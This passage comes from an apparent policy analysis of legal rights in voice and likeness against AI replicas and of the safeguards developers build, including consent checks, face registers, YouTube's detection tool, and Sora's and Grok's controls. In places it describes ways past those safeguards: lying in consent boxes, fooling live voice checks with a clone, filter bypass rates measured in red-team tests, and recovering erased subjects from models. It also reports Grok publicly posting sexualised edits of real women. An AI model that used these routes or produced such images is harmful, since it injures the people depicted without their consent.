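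The old label may keep its power to sue because the bill gives that power to any company that "has, directly or indirectly, entered into" an exclusive recording contract with the artist. The clause does not require the contract to be current.

She could avoid most of this with better drafting. The license could end when she leaves, require her approval of each song, and make the label destroy the model. The union's agreement with the labels already contains some of these protections. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) lists separate written consent for each project, a general ban on blanket consent, and a takedown remedy for disputed tracks. Under those terms, the old label would have needed her consent again after 2031, and she could have refused. High-earning artists who sell their assets come under special rules. But the agreement lasts only until December 31, 2026, so a singer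 who signs in 2028 will depend on whatever replaces it.

Chinese law, unlike the bill, would let her end the license early. Under Article 1022 of the Civil Code, someone who has licensed their likeness or voice for a fixed term can do this for a legitimate reason, after reasonable notice, although they may have to compensate the licensee. Denmark's draft, by contrast, would let performers transfer their rights over imitations.

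### After death

Heirs could do what the singer could not. They could sell the right outright, and the ten-year limit on licenses would no longer apply.

The right lasts for ten years after death. Its holder can then renew it up to twelve times for five years each, for a maximum of 70 years. Each renewal requires a notice to the Copyright Office and proof that the holder made active, authorized public use of the person's voice or likeness in the previous two years. Rothman objected that this rewards families who commercialize the dead. A widower who turns down every offer would lose the right after ten years, and anyone could then publish replicas of his wife unless a state law stopped them.

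The committee's text makes renewal easier for performers' heirs. Keeping a recording or film on sale now counts as use, so the singer's heirs could renew the right without licensing any replicas, as long as her albums stayed on streaming services. A nurse's family would usually have nothing on sale, so they would still lose the right after ten years.

The bill would also create rights in replicas of people who died long ago. If someone died at least ten years before the law passed, the right holder would have to register within 90 days of the law's effective date and show use in the two years before the law passed. A registered right in replicas of Marilyn Monroe, whose heirs lost under New York law, could last until 2032, and one in replicas of Presley until 2047.

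Rothman also worries that the right would form part of the dead person's taxable estate, so heirs who wanted no replicas might have to license some to pay the tax. Few families would face this, because the federal estate tax starts at $15 million for people who die in 2026. Those who did would find it hard to predict how much they owed. The IRS valued Michael Jackson's image and likeness at $161 million, but in 2021 the Tax Court put it at about $4 million.

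Rothman and the legal scholar Anita Allen think rights after death should follow the dead person's wishes, in coordination with relatives. The bill lets the singer choose who inherits the right to her voice, but it has no provision for her to forbid replicas permanently. If her heir sold the right to a licensing company, the buyer would decide whether to allow replicas.

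## What each framework would require developers to build, and whether it works

A developer can respect the right to a singer's voice, whoever ends up holding it, only if its product can recognize that voice or refuse to imitate anyone. Copyright instead requires the developer to know where its training data came from and keep the model from repeating it. Companies have built versions of most of these safeguards since 2023, and some have published figures on how well they work.

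### Safeguards by framework and product

The table shows what a cautious developer or host would build. The copyright column assumes that unlicensed training is unlawful, which US courts have not settled.

| Product | Copyright | NO FAKES Act | Broader identity rights, as in China or Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image, video or music generator | Licensed data, records of its sources, and a filter against copying | No filter, but no advertising that promises replicas of named people | Limits on naming or uploading real people, and checks of outputs |
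| Service that clones a customer's voice sample | Permission to use the sample recording | The same as for a general generator | Proof that the speaker agreed |
| Menu of ready-made voices | A license for the recordings | A signed license, at least for a voice sold under the speaker's name | The speaker's own consent, whoever owns the recordings |
| General model that anyone can download | Licensed data before release | No filter | The same as for a general generator, but only before release |
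| Site for users' uploads | Removal after a notice | Removal after a notice, and blocking of exact copies | Removal after a complaint |

Copyright mostly requires developers to keep records showing the source and license of every file. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion because of how it had obtained its books. A filter then compares each output with an index of protected works, and can look for long runs of identical words in lyrics or for the sound pattern of a known recording. Characters are harder to detect, since a new picture of Chewbacca may share no pixels with any frame of the films. A copyright filter would not stop a new song in Drake's voice if the song copied no protected work.

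The NO FAKES Act would require much less of general-purpose developers, because its safe harbor protects them whether or not they filter anything. A visible label would usually protect a publisher under Denmark's draft but is no defense under the NO FAKES Act. Developers increasingly add marks that viewers can't see. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the company's images carry C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, and its latest image model also embeds SynthID, Google DeepMind's hidden watermark. Such marks help investigators trace a fake but do not stop anyone from believing it.

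### Proof that the speaker agreed

A voice-cloning service has the easiest technical task because it only needs to compare two voices. It can show the customer a newly generated sentence, record them reading it aloud, and check that their voice matches the sample they uploaded.

Few services went that far in 2025. Investigators for Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit, tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio with six companies' products. Their report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, found that four of the companies did not take basic steps to prevent unauthorized cloning. Those four companies, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, only asked customers to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the legal right to clone the voice, IT Brew (2025) reported. Descript made customers read a consent statement aloud, but the investigators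 found this easy to get around. Resemble AI's safeguards were also better than a ticked box but not reliable.

The test dates from March 2025, and the services may have improved since. Even so, it shows why a legal duty to "obtain consent" can mean very little in practice, since a customer can tick a box and lie. The box may still help the company in court, because a toolmaker's liability under the ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act depends on what the toolmaker knew. Someone could also fool a live check by cloning a voice on a service with weak safeguards, then having the clone read the sentence aloud to a stricter service.

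### Searching for everyone's face

A general image generator is harder to check, because its developers don't know in advance whom to look for. To check an output, the system first finds the face in the picture and straightens it. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. Engineers train the network on many pictures of each person, so two pictures of one person produce similar lists. The system compares the template with every template in a register of protected people and reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold. A voice check works the same way.

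Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more real ones, for example when an actor has grown a beard. Suppose the threshold gives a false match for one wrong person in a million. The average number of false matches per image is then the size of the register divided by a million. The US standards agency NIST uses the one-in-a-million rate to compare face-recognition algorithms on visa photographs, which are much clearer than most pictures online. The table assumes one face per image and treats the comparisons as independent.

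| People in the register | Average false matches per image | Chance that a harmless image matches somebody | Rate needed to flag only 1 harmless image in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 celebrities | 0.005 | 0.5% | 1 in 5 million |
| 100,000 performers | 0.1 | About 10% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 million people | 10 | Over 99.99% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 340 million, roughly the US population | 340 | Practically 100% | 1 in 340 billion |

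If the generator checked each picture against 5,000 celebrities, it would wrongly refuse about one harmless picture in 200, which a company might tolerate. With 10 million people, nearly every invented face would match about ten strangers, and the check would be useless. A stricter threshold would not solve this, because at one false match in 10 billion comparisons the system would miss many real matches and still confuse identical twins. Enforcement is therefore much harder to automate for a right that covers everyone than for one that covers only celebrities, even though the case for personality rights rests on treating both groups alike. The NO FAKES Act avoids this problem because it doesn't require such checks.

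A developer could search the register only when a prompt names somebody, but customers can describe a person without naming them. Even a correct match would not show whether the picture is allowed, because the person may have agreed to it or it may be satire, and a template contains no information about either.

The register would also be a large database of biometric data. People who want to keep their faces out of AI systems would first have to submit their facial data, which they could not change after a leak as they could a password. If the developer also scanned the photographs that customers upload, it might need written consent under Illinois's biometric law from everyone shown in them.

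### YouTube's register

YouTube already runs a register of this kind. A person who enrolls submits a government ID and a short video of their face, according to YouTube's help page. YouTube builds a template from that video and the person's own uploads, and keeps it for up to three years after they last sign in, unless they withdraw. It then searches newly uploaded videos for the person's face. This requires scanning every face in those videos, including children's, though YouTube says it immediately discards the scans of people who haven't enrolled.

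YouTube first offered likeness detection to its paid creators in 2025. In March 2026 it added a pilot group of officials, journalists and political candidates (YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*), and by that summer any adult could use the service.

YouTube can cope with false matches better than an image generator can because it sends them to the person concerned, who decides whether to act, while a generator has to decide within seconds whether to show a picture. If users uploaded 10 million new faces a day and the false-match rate were one in a million, each enrolled person would receive about ten false matches a day, however many others had enrolled. That is tedious but manageable.

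However, many of the videos on YouTube are real, which is a problem a generator does not have. The help page warns that the list may include genuine clips of the person, which they can't have removed under the privacy rules. If they own the footage, they may be able to send a copyright request. YouTube also considers whether a video is parody or satire before removing it.

There is little evidence on the tool's accuracy. YouTube calls it experimental and acknowledges that it misses some fakes. According to the news site Techyes, the company has described the number of removal requests as "very small", but that could mean there are few harmful fakes, that people don't mind most of them, or that the tool doesn't find them.

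YouTube has gradually given likeness claims some of the features of copyright claims. In August 2026 it put both kinds of claim in one menu and added four categories for disputing a likeness claim (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). An important difference is that a copyright owner can leave a matched video up and take its advertising revenue, whereas a person who finds their own face in a video gets no share.

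Later, in September, YouTube began using voices to make its face matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). On December 4, it began offering artists a tool that searches for AI imitations of their singing, according to the company's announcement (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). Artists can request removal or leave the song up.

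If YouTube's tool works, it would solve most of the problem Universal had with "Heart on My Sleeve" in 2023. Drake's representatives could find each re-upload by its sound, even without a producer tag. They could also find a copy with half a second trimmed off, which the exact fingerprints in the NO FAKES Act would miss. No US statute required YouTube to build the tool, and the bill would not either. But the text printed by the U.S. Senate would protect companies that use such tools, because using one to remove material would not by itself count as knowing about a violation.

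### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with an app for sharing its videos, on September 30, 2025. It had different rules for living people, the dead and copyright owners.

Living people had to opt in to appear in OpenAI's Sora app, while the dead had no protection by default. The app refused text prompts for public figures and did not accept uploaded images of realistic-looking people, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). Someone who wanted to appear could record a "cameo", decide who could use it, see every video made with it, including other people's drafts, and withdraw permission at any time (OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025)). The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let the public use his. Copyright owners, by contrast, had to opt out if they didn't want their characters in the app, as Cartoon Brew reported.

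These defaults gave more protection to the people with weaker legal rights. OpenAI asked permission from living people, who had no federal right in their likeness, but left it to studios to object, even though studios had a federal claim with large statutory damages. The rules were also hard to apply together. A live-action character such as Walter White of *Breaking Bad* belongs to a studio, but his face is Bryan Cranston's, so one rule could allow a picture that the other forbade.

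Cranston complained to SAG-AFTRA after Sora produced his voice and likeness without his consent, although OpenAI's policy forbade it. On October 20, in a joint statement with Cranston, the union and talent agencies, OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards (reproduced in Geek Therapy, *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections*, 2025). One of those agencies, United Talent Agency, had already criticized the use of its clients' work and likeness without consent, credit or pay (MPR News, 2025).

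The dispute over the dead centered on Martin Luther King Jr. His daughter Bernice King objected to "demeaning, disjointed" videos of him, and OpenAI paused them, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI cited free-speech interests in depicting historical figures but said families should ultimately have control, and it let the estates of other historical figures request the same treatment (Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*). *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, criticized this approach for leaving estates to search the internet for misuse. The criticism is fair, because an opt-out helps only families who know about the app and have someone to write to the company.

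Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners control over characters "similar to the opt-in model for likeness" (Altman, in *Sora update #1*). By March 2026, OpenAI was accepting some uploaded images of people under stricter moderation, but it still blocked public figures who had not recorded themselves for the app.

OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, 2026, because the service used too much computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, and not because its consent rules had failed. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company might bring it back. Sora shows that a large developer can ask living people for consent by default. It also shows that a developer can change its rules within three weeks when stars, unions and studios complain, though an ordinary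 person who appeared in a Sora video would have had much less influence.

### How much gets through the filters

OpenAI tested Sora's output filters with thousands of prompts its testers designed to get around them. The filters stopped 98.4% of sexual videos that used a person's likeness and allowed 97.6% of harmless videos in the same category. If each deliberate attempt independently had a 1.6% chance of getting through, someone who made 50 would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can reduce that risk by suspending people who keep trying.

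OpenAI's newer image model did about as well in September 2026, although the company warned that its greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes. The larger version let through 1.09% of hostile prompts overall and 1.64% in a mixed category that includes fabricated or compromising pictures of real people. The previous model let through 2.08% in that category, but the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts, so ordinary use would produce far fewer failures.

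These figures measure whether the filters stop harmful content, not whether they stop unauthorized likenesses. The Sora test had no category for inoffensive videos of real people who had not agreed to them, the kind of video Cranston complained about.

### Seedance 2.0 and Grok

Two products caused similar disputes in early 2026. In February the Chinese company ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a video generator. Within days, a filmmaker's realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, made from a two-line prompt, spread around the world. Hollywood studios and SAG-AFTRA objected, Disney sent a legal demand, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards.

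Around the New Year, users of X replied to photographs of women by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to put the women in bikinis, and Grok posted the edited pictures publicly. X first restricted the feature to paying customers, then said in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing.

The Seedance clip involved film stars, whose union and studios could put pressure on ByteDance. Many of the women in the Grok pictures were not famous. A woman who took the original photograph herself could have sent X a copyright notice, because the edited picture copied hers, but she would have had no copyright claim if a friend had taken the photograph.

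The safeguard that Grok lacked was also much simpler to build. A system has to recognize Cruise to block the Cruise clip, but it can refuse to undress someone in an uploaded photograph without knowing who the person is. It only has to detect a person in the picture and understand the request, so it needs no register, template or proof of identity. This is a practical argument for laws against particular harms. A developer can enforce a ban on sexual images of real people for everyone, famous or not, while a general right in one's likeness is hard to enforce automatically for anyone outside a short list.

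### When anyone can download the model

These filters all run on computers that the developer controls. If the developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer without the filters. They can also train it to generate another person's face.

The usual way to make an image model imitate a particular person is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on file and leaves the original model unchanged. Making one takes about 20 photographs of the person, a powerful graphics card and 15 minutes of training. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models labeled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. One user had uploaded 975 of the models.

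The "celebrity" label was often wrong, and one person described this way had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues examined about 2,000 deepfake models more closely and found that 96% depicted women. The true total of deepfake models is probably higher, because the researchers could not count those that people kept private.

The hosts' rules had limited effect. Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, banned content published without the consent of the people it represents, but the researchers still found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai restricted sexual pictures of real people on its pages but not the models that could make them. After it banned models of real people in May 2025, users uploaded copies of thousands of them to Hugging Face.

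Developers could try to remove a person from a model before release, either by leaving her pictures out of the training data or by training the finished model further so that her name produces a generic face. In 2023 researchers at New York University tested several of these erasure methods on image models and recovered the erased subjects from all of them, using specially trained prompts and without changing the weights. Erasure also doesn't stop add-ons, because a customer can train one on 20 photographs of a woman even if the model can't already produce her likeness.

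Licensing training data has the same limit. A developer could pay for every picture in its dataset, publish the weights, and have no control over the 20 photographs that a stranger adds later. The stranger might be liable for copyright infringement for copying all 20. If the photographers had registered their pictures in time, the minimum award would be $15,000, three times what the woman would get under the NO FAKES Act. But the money would go to the photographers, and the stranger could argue fair use.

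The law can still reach people who act in public, such as those who upload an add-on or post pictures made with it, and it can make sites remove both. It is much less effective against private use. Even where the law forbids making an image, as in China, the victim would rarely find out, and a court can't easily remove a model from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.
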